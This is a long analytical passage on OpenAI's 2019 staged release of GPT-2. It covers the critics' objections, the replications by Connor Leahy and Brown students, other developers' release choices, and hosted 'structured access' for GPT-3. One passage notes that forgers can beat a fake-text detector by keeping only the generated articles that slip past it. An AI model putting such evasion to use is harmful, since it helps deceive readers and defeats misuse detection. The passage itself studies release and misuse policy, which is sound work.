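Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, thought his fellow researchers had overlooked why GPT-2 mattered. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he argued that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what such a model could write. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

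Similarly, a reader of Lipton's blog said he had published machine-learning papers in the 1980s but had since moved to another field, and had no idea that programs could now write long, coherent passages. GPT-2 was news to him, even if it was ordinary progress to a specialist. Lipton answered that the public should know the state of the art, but that a splashy press release mixed with a poorly explained policy was a bad way to tell them.

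Lipton's explanation for the coverage was partly economic. In his account, readers want stories about AI whether or not anything has happened, journalists are under pressure to publish more of them, and the blogs of famous laboratories are a reliable enough source. This explains why a modest advance could become a big story, but it applies to almost any OpenAI announcement. It does not explain why the press called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, a claim that depended on OpenAI's refusal to release something.

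GPT-2's lack of novelty is a better objection to the withholding than to the coverage. Lipton asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding the model if many laboratories could build the same thing. One commenter replied that OpenAI had already answered this by saying it expected others to catch up and hoped to gain some time for discussion. Lipton said that addressing a question was not the same as answering it convincingly. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, so Lipton was right that OpenAI's lead would be short, though perhaps not as short as he expected.

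### Was the danger exaggerated?

On 19 February Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. He labelled the post as trolling. The joke had a reasonable point, which is that being able to produce falsehoods is not enough to make something a menace. But OpenAI's stated concern was deceptive text "at scale", and a program can produce as much of it as its owner's computers allow, without the pay and rest a human propagandist needs.

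TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) questioned whether more text would help a liar much. It gave the example of a group of Macedonian teenagers who ran successful fake news sites around the 2016 American election. They had poor English and assembled most of their stories from other websites, but their sites looked trustworthy and people wanted to click their headlines. GPT-2 could not supply a reputation or an audience.

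This is a good argument about fake news articles, the misuse that got most of the attention, but a weaker one about the other misuses on OpenAI's list. Fake product reviews and spam comments don't depend on readers trusting a publication, and they work partly because there are so many of them.

Lipton thought the danger was real. In 2015 he had trained an earlier kind of language model to invent product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer, and he had considered the technology a risk ever since. He objected that OpenAI treated its own model as special, and he denied that GPT-2 changed the threat much. Not all the critics who said "exaggerated" meant this. LeCun was mocking the idea that such text was a serious threat.

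OpenAI later looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of it. That supports the critics, but for the reasons in the previous section it is weak evidence about the most capable groups. Nobody had this evidence in February, when the critics were judging from the paper and the samples, and OpenAI from a few months at most with the model. Neither had grounds for as much confidence as the headlines expressed.

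### Closing off research

Many people objected to the secrecy itself, and OpenAI's name made the company easy to criticize. One Twitter user suggested renaming it "AIGatekeeper". The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* said the company's "love affair with open source" was over. Withholding parts of a project was fairly common, as The Next Web noted, but most laboratories did it without a public explanation.

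The complaint that withholding GPT-2 hurt science is in tension with the claim that the model was nothing special, because science would lose little if dozens of laboratories were about to build the same model. Someone can hold both views by distinguishing large laboratories, which could replicate GPT-2, from everyone else, who couldn't afford to. Howard made this distinction, and he thought excluding the second group did real harm.

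The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure". Security researchers who practice it delay publication but intend to publish. The EFF wrote that OpenAI had no date or plan for a final release and was using a respectable term to justify keeping research from the public. It also argued that OpenAI had no vendor to warn because the weakness lay in society, so the public had to be told.

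The EFF was right in February about the missing plan, and for three months the decision to withhold the model looked permanent. The objection became much weaker in May, when OpenAI announced the staged release, and no longer applied after OpenAI published the full model in November.

That summer, Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built his own version of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. His reason was that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models. OpenAI had partly addressed this objection by publishing samples in May, but researchers still needed to study retrained versions of the full model.

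### Journalists before researchers

Matt Gardner, a language-technology researcher, wrote on Twitter that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model, but journalists had. He added that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Lipton also thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage, because the big stories came out at the same time as its post.

The record largely supports Gardner on access. Wired and the Guardian had both entered their own prompts, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, also describes a demo that OpenAI opened to selected news outlets. In its post, OpenAI thanks several outsiders for comments on drafts, including the language researcher Sam Bowman, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe and the law professor Ryan Calo. But commenting on a draft is different from testing a model, and OpenAI announced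 only in May that it was sharing the larger versions with research partners. For about three months, then, the outsiders known to have used the withheld model mostly lacked the training to dispute OpenAI's claims about it.

The critics' best-supported objection is that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2 to reporters but not to sceptical academics. OpenAI could easily have avoided this by giving a few such academics the same demo, with no more risk of a leak. In that respect the launch fits the claim of hype, since one would expect a developer seeking publicity to court the press and keep experts away.

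Lipton reports that Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the "too dangerous" claims as clickbait. He found some support for her accusation in the company's history, since the *New York Times* had earlier covered its unsurprising result that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns unwanted behaviour. The GPT-2 post came with an animation of dancing text and ended by inviting people excited about language models to apply for a job.

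Yet a laboratory that sincerely wanted to warn the public would also have called the newspapers. OpenAI wrote in its post that people would need to become more sceptical of text they found online, and a technical paper would hardly have reached them. Publicity was therefore part of the stated plan, and the embargo alone is not enough to establish OpenAI's motive for seeking it. Despite his sharpest criticism, Lipton thought both sides might be partly right, and that OpenAI's staff could have been genuinely alarmed by the fake articles their model wrote.

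### The case for waiting

Howard wrote his post because he had seen few serious arguments on either side apart from OpenAI's own. He thought a good-faith critic would have to address what OpenAI's researchers had written about misuse, which the critics he had read had not done. He then tried to make the case for release himself but couldn't settle the question.

Howard compared releasing GPT-2 without warning to a "zero-day", a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has had a chance to prepare for it. Specialists had warned about such models before, but Howard observed that people rarely take a threat seriously until they can see it. Withholding the model would give them at least a couple of months to prepare, and he was reluctant to let unannounced threats of this kind become acceptable in AI.

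The EFF's objection that there was no vendor to warn weakens this comparison somewhat, though less than it first appears. Howard's argument required only that a warning before a release be useful. With GPT-2, social networks could use the time to work on detectors, and readers could get used to the idea that a machine might have written a fluent article. Both are poor substitutes for a software patch, and a couple of months is not long for either. Howard and the EFF also agreed that the wider public would eventually need to understand the technology.

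Howard thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily pay to train its own model. The only practical defence he saw was for many people to use the same tools to identify and counter false text. Withholding GPT-2 would keep those tools from small organisations but not from such a government, while releasing it would bring malicious use sooner. He called both outcomes bad, and on whether OpenAI should release the model he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

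Clark defended the decision on Twitter mainly as a way to start a discussion. On 15 February he asked how anyone should assess the risk of a system whose abilities become clear only in testing, and who should assess it. These were good questions, and AI had no outside body to answer them. But OpenAI's position was weak on the second, because it had decided alone. Lipton answered this defence by saying that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to open a serious debate.

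Some supporters cared more about establishing a habit of caution than about GPT-2 itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that OpenAI's choice was justified because weighing possible misuse before release was the only sustainable path for AI research. On this view, developers should practise restraint while mistakes do little harm, and it hardly matters if the first model turns out to be harmless. Supporters tended to overlook the risk that the public, if it came to think the first warning was false, might be slower to believe the next one. To limit that risk, a developer has to say clearly when it is withholding a model for practice. OpenAI repeatedly called its policy an experiment, but the headlines left that out.

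The podcast host Sam Charrington eventually brought together Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI with Anandkumar, Robert Munro and Stephen Merity for an hour-long discussion, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (Charrington, 2019). OpenAI's representatives repeated that the release was an experiment in how to disclose potentially harmful research, and the critics repeated their objections. The Next Web doubted that many people who had seen the headlines would watch the discussion.

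### Why the charge of hype lasted

The headlines led the public to expect harm if GPT-2 was released. OpenAI published the full model after nine months, and nothing conspicuous happened. On 7 November, two days after the release, Nieman Lab ran Benton's *This text-generation algorithm is supposedly so good it's frightening. Judge for yourself* (2019). Anyone who tried the model could see it repeat itself and drift off topic, and could reasonably wonder why it had caused such alarm.

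OpenAI had said only that it was unsure whether GPT-2 would prove dangerous, and a developer that is unsure may well release a model once it has learned more. But most readers had taken "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own opinion, so when the danger did not appear, OpenAI seemed to have been boasting. The schedule and the partner studies show that the release fits caution at least as well, though few people who remembered the headline would have followed them.

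Later models made the worry look even sillier. Nolan, writing for Fortune in 2025, describes GPT-2 as a program that managed a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs or gibberish. But GPT-2 should be compared with the programs that came before it, and in 2019 even people who disliked the headlines were impressed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one headline "overwrought", but she also called GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike" and said that an earlier text-generating program was like a dripping tap next to GPT-2's Niagara Falls.

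The charge of hype is also hard to disprove. OpenAI got a great deal of attention, whether or not it meant to, and a skeptic can explain the withholding as a way to create mystery and the release as a way to renew interest. Testing that suspicion would require evidence of what OpenAI's staff said to each other before February 2019. The public has the Charter and the 2018 report on malicious use, which show that several of them had held these worries for at least a year. The documents don't rule out that they also expected and welcomed the coverage.

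### How OpenAI came to remember it

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, lent some support to the company's critics. It explained that OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. Under the old view, OpenAI wrote, the way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave the withholding of GPT-2 as an example. It argued that iterative deployment was the better approach.

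Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving, accused the company on X of rewriting history. Nolan reports that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that approach, since OpenAI published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that OpenAI seemed to be concluding that concerns are alarmist until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company should "just keep shipping".

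The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the reason for the decision. The announcement lists ordinary misuses such as spam and fake news, and does not mention AGI or a sudden jump. It calls GPT-2 a possible early sign of concerns that "may grow over time", which sounds like a gradual view of progress. But Brundage oversimplifies the release. OpenAI did publish a small model in February, but it did not commit to publishing the rest in steps until May, so "100% consistent" describes the whole nine months better than the original decision. He also had a personal stake in how people remembered it.

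OpenAI's version also has some truth in it. The company treated GPT-2 partly as practice, and wrote in 2019 that it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study for later decisions. But a developer can want practice because it expects risks to grow slowly. The 2025 post ties the practice to a belief about AGI that the 2019 announcement does not support.

OpenAI seems to have revised the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" and says OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The version on OpenAI's site uses "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The word "initially" corrects an error, since OpenAI had released the whole model in 2019. "Outsized" is milder than "disproportionate" but leaves the judgement much the same.

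Mowshowitz agreed that the worries about GPT-2 look silly now, but only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what a freely available program of that quality would do, and he thought it was sensible to find out by testing it while OpenAI could still switch it off. That approach fits hosted access better than OpenAI's staged release, because the company could not recall a version after publishing its weights and could only withhold the next size.

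Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of OpenAI, told Nolan that the 2025 post felt like "marketing" and was "a way to hype AGI". Critics had accused OpenAI of hype in 2019 for being too cautious about a model, and did so again in 2025 when it explained why it would be less cautious in future. Either charge could be right, but if withholding a model and defending its release both count as signs of hype, the accusation does little to distinguish one motive from another.

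OpenAI's account had shifted again by 2026, when Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos gave people a new reason to bring up GPT-2. Altman called the fear "misplaced", which conceded more to the critics of 2019 than the announcement had. But he also credited that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. This moved him towards Brundage's view that the two belonged together, whereas the company's post a year earlier had presented them as opposites.

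## Could others rebuild GPT-2, and did other developers follow OpenAI's example?

OpenAI could keep GPT-2 private, but it had published a description of the model and could not stop others from building a copy. When the public got one therefore depended on how much a copy cost to build and whether its builders chose to share it. Within months, students in Munich and at Brown University both tried to build one, and they made opposite choices about sharing it.

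### The price of a copy

OpenAI had not said what GPT-2 cost to train, so Howard estimated it the day after the announcement. Its predecessor, GPT, had taken a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most models. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Howard guessed that OpenAI had found faster methods since then but had also trained GPT-2 for longer, and he assumed that the two effects cancelled out. That left him with 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon was renting out spare eight-GPU servers for $7.34 an hour, so ten of them for 30 days would cost

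10 × 720 × $7.34 ≈ $53,000.

Howard estimated that training the model would cost about $50,000, and thought trial and error might double that. Someone with more time could buy a machine with eight GPUs for about $20,000 and train the model in ten months.

His assumption about the two effects was little more than a guess, but students at Brown later arrived at a similar price. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its full 1.5-billion-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a copy, including the weights. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students did not have to pay this, because Google provided the computing through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme.

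The two were master's students who had never worked on language models. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they built their own from Reddit links, as OpenAI had, and removed duplicates and very short texts. They had to guess at OpenAI's exact filters, and they say they tried several times to reach its researchers without success. The training code was easier because they adapted it from Grover, the academic fake-news generator, and hardly changed its settings. The $50,000 therefore doesn't include the work of Grover's developers, whose code was free to use.

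To compare their copy with the original, the students used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text x of n words, to which the model gives the probability p(x),

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n).

The Brown copy's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the test datasets. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The students also published their training data, OpenWebText, which attracted new interest once chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

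Training has become far cheaper since. Willison (2024) reported that a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20. OpenAI never withheld that version. The full model has about 12.5 times as many parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would cost about $250 if cost rises in proportion to size. A good copy would need more text and cost more, but still a small fraction of $50,000.

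### An undergraduate changes his mind

Connor Leahy thought he had replicated GPT-2 before the Brown students did. He was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning, and he spent most of April and May 2019 in a university computer lab building a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimates that he put in 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He got the expensive part, computing power, for free from the TensorFlow Research Cloud team. Whenever he ran short, he told the team, and they usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. He eventually had a cluster of Google's AI processors that he believed was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

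The same Google programme provided the computing for both attempts. Howard had mentioned that Google offered free computing to researchers. The two cases suggest that the market price of computing was a poor guide to who could build a copy. A propagandist might have found it harder to get such help, but Leahy's account describes little vetting.

Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan as deliberate defiance of OpenAI's strategy. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy did not publish the model.

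By then he also knew that the copy was poor. He had made beginner's mistakes in testing it, such as letting training texts into the test data. With OpenAI's help he obtained reliable perplexities, which he published in Leahy's *Addendum*:

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could. But the paper left out details of the training, and he had replaced the usual method of adjusting the parameters with one that needed less memory. The Brown students started from another group's working code and did much better. Two attempts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that starting from working code helped at least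 as much as having a large computer.

Leahy acknowledged that a model that bad could have done little direct harm, but he gave two reasons for withholding it. Someone might continue its training instead of starting from scratch, and he thought releasing it would undermine his message. He also thought its quality hardly affected his main argument. He believed he had found the faults and could fix them easily, and he was tempted to try, but did not.

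This is the clearest case of OpenAI persuading someone to follow its example. Leahy had to break a public promise and set aside two months of work, though the work was worth less than he had first believed. He had already departed from OpenAI's timetable, however, by publishing a model slightly larger than its May release. By his account, his model was the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public.

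### What the other developers did

OpenAI had no authority over the groups that had copied GPT-2. It talked to some of them, but admitted that these conversations were awkward, because they involved talking candidly about systems that companies wanted to keep private and because it was often unclear whom to approach. Several developers nevertheless made their release decisions public.

| Who | What they released in 2019 | Reason given |
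|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | Code at once; the largest weights on request at first, and to everyone some months later | Defenders need a generator in order to build detectors |
| Hugging Face | A chatbot demonstration, without its large GPT-2 model | Ethical concerns |
| Leahy | Smaller models only | A shortcut for others; his message |
| AI21 Labs (HAIM) | A version with 345 million parameters | Public models were already that size |
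| Nvidia | No recorded release of its 8.3-billion-parameter model by August | None recorded |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | The full copy and its dataset | Copying is easy, and the model helps detection |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | The full model at once, with an analysis of its social effects | Researchers need access to guard against misuse |

The Grover team built a fake-news generator to imitate what a propagandist might do and learn to catch the result. The team argued that malicious groups could easily build their own generator, that defenders had to study the attack, and that secrecy was a poor protection. These are arguments for publishing, yet the team at first made researchers email them for the largest weights. That was a reasonable compromise for a model whose output, OpenAI noted, could be more plausible than propaganda written by people, but it was hard to carry out. Ovadya and Whittlestone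 (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, cite Grover when they describe researchers trying to work out whether the people who ask for a model are malicious, often by searching for them on Google.

OpenAI had withheld its training code, but the Brown students built their copy of GPT-2 with the code published for Grover, whose developers broadly shared OpenAI's caution. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem, in which two pieces of research can each look harmless but be open to misuse when combined.

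If every developer follows AI21's rule of matching what is already public, whoever publishes the largest model sets the limit for all of them, even though one more model of the same size adds little danger. OpenAI itself raised that limit to 774 million parameters in August.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he said that such models were dangerous, and that this was a reason for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe report both statements. Socher may have learned something in between, but he recommended publication both times, so it is hard to believe that his view of the danger decided his position.

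Other companies' decisions to hold models back are weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than they seem, because companies usually keep expensive products private anyway. Hugging Face did discuss the ethics of its decision in public, and OpenAI counted it among the developers that had adopted a similar approach. Nvidia gave no explanation, so its reasons are unclear.

### Would publication help attackers or defenders more?

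Grover's developers, Socher and the Brown students all borrowed their argument for openness from computer security. Gokaslan pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI had waited several months. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that software is an unusual field, and proposed that researchers ask what each side would gain from a particular publication.

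In 2019 people who favoured release often pointed to governments, which can hire their own researchers and so gain little from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe object that this argument considers only the most capable attackers and ignores the many with less talent and computing power. The same objection applies to the Brown release. Gokaslan and Cohen showed that two able students with free computing could rebuild GPT-2, and concluded that an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could do so too. But by posting the weights, they also gave the model to people who couldn't have rebuilt it themselves.

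Defenders benefit only if they can turn what they learn into a protection that people will use, and many weaknesses are harder to fix than a software flaw. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think much misuse of AI is even harder to fix, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful for anyone to give up.

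Those who favoured publication answered, with good reason, that a generator helps to train a detector. But Grover's developers themselves found that if someone ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that got past it, the detector did much worse on the remaining articles unless it could train on many new examples of that kind. A public detector therefore helps forgers too. Some detectors would also be impractical. To catch synthetic voices, a telephone company might have to monitor everybody's calls, and it would sometimes accuse real callers of being fake. A defender like Facebook, which has many AI researchers, could probably discover what it needs without the publication.

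Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They support this with comparisons and examples but don't measure how often it happens. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security. Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, so he was not entirely an outsider. Still, their argument weakens the assumption that openness is safer by default, and neither Socher nor the Brown students had offered much evidence for that assumption beyond the analogy with software.

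Ovadya and Whittlestone took no side on how much to release. They distinguished the dangers of publishing different things. Finished software helps people with almost no technical skill, while models, code and data help those who have some. A publication can also draw attention to a misuse that an attacker had not thought of. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. For example, OpenAI kept the model from moderately skilled people by withholding the weights, but it described the misuses to the world's press. Ovadya and Whittlestone would not necessarily consider that publicity a mistake, because companies may not build defences until the public is worried.

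Ovadya and Whittlestone also answered a common argument for release, that nobody had yet misused the technology. They pointed out that a method can exist for years before anyone makes it convenient. Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expression in a video, had been known for three years, but its developers had not released the code and nobody had turned it into an easy product. By contrast, making realistic synthetic faces took some expertise for over a year, until websites let anyone produce one with a click. They compared this to a ratchet, because easy access is very hard to reverse. If they are right, a developer can do some good by withholding a convenient version of something that experts already know how to build. Critics who said that GPT-2 was easy to copy rarely dealt with this point.

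### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, an organisation to which OpenAI and other AI companies belong, tried to get developers to agree on a procedure for such decisions instead of making them alone. It held a dinner with OpenAI in early 2019 to discuss publication norms and published a summary. By June the two had begun a research project to draw up questions that scientists might ask themselves before publishing, and ways to reach a decision. Solaiman and colleagues say that the project considered staged release and internal reviews.

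Some of the Partnership's members were already trying out its ideas that year. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a steering committee from the Partnership to help design a competition for detecting deepfakes. Salesforce tried the ideas when it decided to publish CTRL, which showed that a company could follow the process and still release everything at once. That result is acceptable if the aim was to make developers think before they published, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped the Partnership would make them more cautious.

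Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed more substantial measures: paying outside experts to assess risky research, setting up a system to vet people who asked for access, and holding regular workshops at the main conferences. They argued that good procedures might even make research more open, because developers were withholding results on their own for lack of a better option. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, told MIT Technology Review in August that staged release had been a "useful experiment", and that the discussions had revealed many details that developers would need to get right.

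### About six months

OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, but anyone who could download and run a large model waited only a little over six. OpenAI wrote in its August post that nobody had yet released a language model of that size to the public, but the Brown students did so before the end of the month. OpenAI's last ten weeks of withholding therefore achieved very little, except perhaps against people who had not heard of the copy.

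Six months is longer than the month or two Lipton had expected, and it fits Howard's guess of at least a couple of months. OpenAI delayed people who had neither the computing power nor the knowledge to build their own model, but it could hardly have delayed a group with Nvidia's resources. Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 by August.

The delay might have been longer if OpenAI had attracted less attention. Leahy and the Brown students were responding to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, and the Brown group wanted partly to show that the policy could not work. By November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that keeping the model secret was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described it and motivated people could rebuild it.

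Reactions to OpenAI's example were lukewarm. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had done little for a model so easy to copy but might give later developers another option. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark of OpenAI said that the field would need past cases to learn from when it built much more powerful systems, and that OpenAI was creating such a case.

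Withholding large models did not become a norm. For a few months in the middle of 2019, Grover's developers, Hugging Face, AI21 and Leahy all held something back, but by the autumn others had published comparable models in full. The habit of explaining a release did spread for a while. Even Salesforce and the Brown students, who released everything, felt obliged to say why this was safe. Looking back on the year, CSET concluded that the field had not agreed on firm norms.

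Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion after 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He found minor successes but slow progress overall, and resistance from researchers and their institutions. He also argues that staged release depends on coordination. Each developer had to trust the others to wait, and two students were enough to make waiting pointless. OpenAI did not use staged release for its next large language model, GPT-3, but kept the weights and sold access.

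## What changed when developers sold access to models they kept?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights for nine months and then published them. It kept the weights of the next model, GPT-3, and in June 2020 began letting approved customers use the model over the internet. OpenAI could now sell access to a model while withholding its weights, so it became harder to tell whether the company kept them for safety or for money.

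### What happens to a request

When someone uses a hosted model, their software sends a prompt and a key identifying their account to the developer's server. The server checks the key, runs the model and returns the output. The developer can screen and record both the prompt and the output, and charge for the service. Nearly every control this gives the developer has both a safety use and a business use.

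| What the developer can do | Safety use | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| Identify users | Ban abusers | Send bills |
| Record requests | Spot misuse | Learn what customers want |
| Limit the number of requests | Slow down spam | Ration computers; make the model harder to copy from its outputs |
| Refuse some applications | Block harmful products | Avoid embarrassment |
| Keep the weights | Stop users removing safeguards | Stop rivals selling the same model |

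Commey's inequality implies that outsiders can learn little about a developer's motive from the last row, because keeping the weights is often both safer and more profitable. Turning away a paying customer whose product looks risky is better evidence, but it is still ambiguous, because a scandal can cost the developer more than that customer pays.

### GPT-3 and the licence to Microsoft

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. When OpenAI (2020) announced the service, it gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, including its safety work. Few organisations could run such large models, so smaller businesses would benefit more from a service. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of the service, whereas it could not change who had access to a published model.

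The second reason explains why OpenAI offered a service but not why it kept the weights private, because it could have offered the service and released the weights too. The other two reasons were money and preventing misuse, and OpenAI listed money first. Its openness about the commercial motive makes the safety reason a little more believable, but doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

OpenAI did impose restrictions that probably cost it business. It began with a private beta, which The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described as free for two months. OpenAI had to approve applications before they went live, and it asked customers who the end users were, how risky the application was and how they would deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. It also promised to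 end access for spam, harassment and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

The Next Web opened its report by noting that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The contrast is fair, but the two decisions were consistent, because OpenAI had worried that it could not take back GPT-2's weights after releasing them, whereas it could close a GPT-3 user's account.

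The deal that followed in September is harder to explain as caution. Microsoft (2020) announced it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. OpenAI (2020) said its existing service would continue unchanged and had already received tens of thousands of applications. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that exclusivity meant "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" (*Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model*). Gizmodo thought Microsoft was shutting out Amazon, its main competitor in cloud computing.

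Giving the model to one large company is less risky than publishing it, so the licence is compatible with a fear of misuse. The exclusivity is harder to justify that way, because it ruled out every other company, however careful. If OpenAI had been concerned only with safety, it would have considered whether other companies could keep the model secure and use it responsibly. Microsoft had also invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

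Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, tweeted that the deal seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured the company (CNN, 2020). Oren Etzioni, who had applauded the intention behind GPT-2's staged release, told GeekWire that OpenAI should change its name to "ClosedAI". The computer scientist Pedro Domingos defended OpenAI by saying it had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories, but he did not defend the idea that it had kept GPT-3 closed for safety.

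Some customers worried about competition. Miles Feldstein, a co-founder of the email company OthersideAI, told Tech Brew (2020) that he expected Microsoft to use GPT-3 to build a rival product. OthersideAI would then depend on a model whose inner workings its competitor could examine.

### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the most developed defence of this kind of arrangement. The title refers to a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to prevent both harmful uses and attempts to get around the controls. "Use controls" decide who may use the system and for what. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop people from altering the system, or building their own copy, to escape the use controls.

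Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a tool and information that people can copy. The debate over GPT-2 was about how much information to release. He thinks choosing an amount can't work well for a technology with good and bad uses, because no amount is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot by Microsoft researchers that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text from it. Users who found substitute code online had the full working chatbot, while the rest had nothing that worked.

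Shevlane similarly criticizes GPT-2's staged release because the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. Hosted access is more precise, because the developer can allow one use and forbid another without changing the model. He compares it to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. The developer can also change the rules later, which is useful when nobody can predict how people will use the technology.

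With GPT-3, OpenAI wanted to prevent customers from building open-ended chatbots, but would probably have accepted one that answered only questions about mathematics. A customer could build this by putting a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss politics. OpenAI could see these prompts, so in theory it would notice if the customer later removed the restriction. In November 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. By then OpenAI may have learned enough to offer one more safely, but its earlier rule had also kept customers out of a market that turned out to be enormous.

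Many people object that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Solaiman warns that contributions to a closed system serve the company's interests, and that the people most affected by AI rarely work there. Shevlane accepts that a developer with something to sell may make bad decisions, and proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules. He also doubts that publishing models spreads power, because it gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how anyone else uses it. And some technologies mainly help those who already have power. Employees, for example, can't simply start using an AI surveillance system to monitor their boss.

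These are good replies to the idea that openness is automatically democratic. They are less help to someone like Feldstein, who needed an assurance that his supplier would not cut him off or favour a competitor, rather than a say over how other people used GPT-3. A copy of the weights would have given him that assurance. Outside oversight was also only a proposal, and in 2020 OpenAI both sold access and decided who got it.

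Hosted access also limits research, because scientists can study a model's answers but not its inner workings unless the developer helps. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a program for examining the model and get back only the results. OpenAI ran an academic programme for GPT-3, but by its own account it started with "a very limited number of researchers" and had tens of thousands of applicants. An outsider who wanted to test OpenAI's claims about misuse could wait a long time, especially as the company gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

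Small laboratories may not be able to afford the servers and staff needed to host their models. Shevlane proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use them. Without something like it, safety rules that require hosting would favour large companies.

### Four image models

In 2022 several developers built programs that make pictures from written descriptions, and they made quite different decisions about who could use them.

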